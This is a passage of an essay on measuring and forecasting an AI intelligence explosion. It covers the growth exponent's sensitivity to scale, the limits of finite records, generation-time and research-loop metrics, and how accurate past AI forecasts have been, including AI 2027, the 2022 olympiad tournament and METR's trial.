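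This shortage matters because Jafari and colleagues treat a failure to find p above 1 as part of a certificate that no singularity is coming. A company with very little data would nearly always fail to find it, so keeping worse records would make this part of the certificate easier to obtain.

The other part of the certificate is a physical cap on progress:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I)bR

R is the number of bits a site can process each second, b is the most capability it can gain per bit, and Φ(I) describes how existing capability affects further progress. R is the smallest of three limits, which are set by the power supply, the speed of memory and the speed at which data can enter and leave the system. For the power limit, the paper uses Landauer's limit on erasing bits, which would allow about 3.5 × 10^29 erasures a second from one gigawatt of usable power at room temperature. Current chips are millions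 of times less efficient than that, so the memory and data limits probably matter sooner.

A fixed R does not prevent a singularity in this equation. If Φ(I) is I², capability can still reach infinity on a fixed power supply. The guarantee holds if Φ(I) grows no faster than I, but the company was trying to find out whether it does. The cap also treats b as a constant, although better software could extract more capability from each bit.

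### Does the exponent depend on the scale?

Jafari and colleagues say that their conclusions do not change if someone multiplies capability by a constant or adds a constant to it. They infer that the exponent itself does not depend on how the benchmarks are weighted or scored. Multiplying by a constant does leave the exponent alone. Adding one does not, as we can check with dI/dt = I², which has an exponent of 2. If another researcher records J = I + c instead, the speed is (J - c)² and the measured exponent is

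p = 2(I + c)/I

The table shows the result when c is 1 and when c is -1.

| I | Exponent measured from I | From I + 1 | From I - 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.02 | 1.98 |

All three researchers are watching the same process, which reaches infinity on the same date for each of them. Their measurements of the exponent agree only once capability is so large that the added constant no longer matters. Early on, when a warning would be most useful, one researcher measures an exponent of almost 4 and another measures almost 0.

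The last column is the closest to what the paper recommends, because the paper's standard scale sets capability to zero on a reference date. If the process above starts from I = 1 on that date, the measured exponent starts at 0 and passes 1 only when I has doubled, by which point half the time to the singularity has passed.

The standard scale also has a finite maximum. It measures how far a system's errors have fallen towards the lowest level achievable on each benchmark, and a system would reach the maximum by getting to that level on every benchmark. Capability on this scale therefore cannot become infinite, whatever the current exponent is.

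### What a finite record cannot show

A better scale would not remove the main difficulty. Ord points out that a singularity depends on how progress responds to capability at every level, however high. Any record covers only some of those levels, so no measurement over a finite period can confirm or rule out a coming singularity without an assumption about the formula that connects the levels.

His example of growth that rises from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, without ever reaching infinity, shows how the exponent can mislead. The pattern follows A = e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and the exponent measured from it is always above 1:

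p = 1 + 10/t²

After three months, p is 2.1. A forecaster who assumed it would stay there would expect a singularity in another three months. After twelve months, p has fallen to 1.07, and the same assumption would put the singularity another twelve months away. The predicted wait always equals the time already elapsed, so the predicted date keeps moving later.

An exponent below 1 today could also rise above 1 once AI takes over the last research tasks, so it would be a mistake to conclude from a low exponent that no explosion will happen. Ord counts an exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against. He suggests also watching how the exponent changes over time, and how quickly and how far companies can shorten the generation time.

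These limits apply only to the infinity itself, so forecasters can still test what a growth equation predicts for the next year or two. Von Foerster's formula, for example, was visibly wrong about population growth by the 1980s, some forty years before the date it gave for an infinite population.

### Measurements that could fail sooner

Generation time is a good candidate for a test because a company can time a round of development without deciding how to measure intelligence. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report it, especially for the main training run and for later training on problems with checkable answers. Suppose a forecaster expects ten doublings of capability in two years. If each round takes six months, only four rounds fit, so each must bring two and a half doublings on average. Within a year, anyone with access to the data could see whether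 the rounds were getting shorter or the gains larger. If neither happened, the forecast would become doubtful.

The relevant interval is the time from one system to the successor it helped build. Release dates are a poor substitute for this measurement. Companies work on several models at once, so one model may be nearly finished before the previous one can help with it.

We also need to know how much of the loop AI has taken over. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, so scores could rise quickly while choosing ideas remained a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures, and the most useful here may be how researchers spend their time. If AI were closing the loop, people should be spending less time on all four stages without taking on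 new work in the loop instead. If they spent that time checking AI's work, they would still be part of the loop.

They also suggest recording which important decisions AI makes, what it has permission to do without approval, and how it compares with people in randomised trials. No measure is reliable enough alone. For example, a company might give its AI more permissions because the AI had improved or because the company had become less careful. Comparing the permissions with the number of errors found later would help to show which.

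### How accurate have the forecasters been?

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion almost month by month, so readers can check it as events unfold. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take about 35 months, until early 2028.

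It was useful for the group to check its predictions for 2025, although it was grading its own work. But those predictions test only the beginning of the story, when AI still did little of the research. In the story, the explosion comes in 2027, and someone who expected steady progress could have made many of the same predictions for 2025.

Other forecasters have greatly underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, gave it 2.3%, and specialists in the field gave it 8.6%. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

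One common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score:

(probability given - outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. On this question the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the specialists 0.84, while a guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. One question is a small sample, but it shows that a good record of forecasting politics and economics may not carry over to AI.

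Experts have also overestimated AI. Before METR's early-2025 trial of AI programming tools, economists and machine learning researchers predicted that the tools would cut the time developers needed by nearly 40%. With the tools, developers took about 20% longer. The mathematics question was about what AI could do in a contest, while the trial measured how much it helped people at work. An intelligence explosion needs both, so we can't use either error to decide which way to correct a forecast of one.

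Current forecasts of general AI differ by decades. In July 2026 the median date on the forecasting platform Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, and the median answer was 2050, assuming general AI arrives before 2100. Its superforecasters said 2047. Part of the gap comes from the institute's demanding definition of general AI, which must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the institute has said that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

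None of these dates is a forecast of an intelligence explosion, because general AI could arrive in 2028 and then improve slowly for lack of chips to run experiments. A more direct question is whether an AI system will build a better successor without human help by a given date. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at 60% and another puts it at 5%. If it happens, the result favours the first forecaster by 12 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the second by only about 2.4 to 1, because the first had given that outcome a 40% chance.
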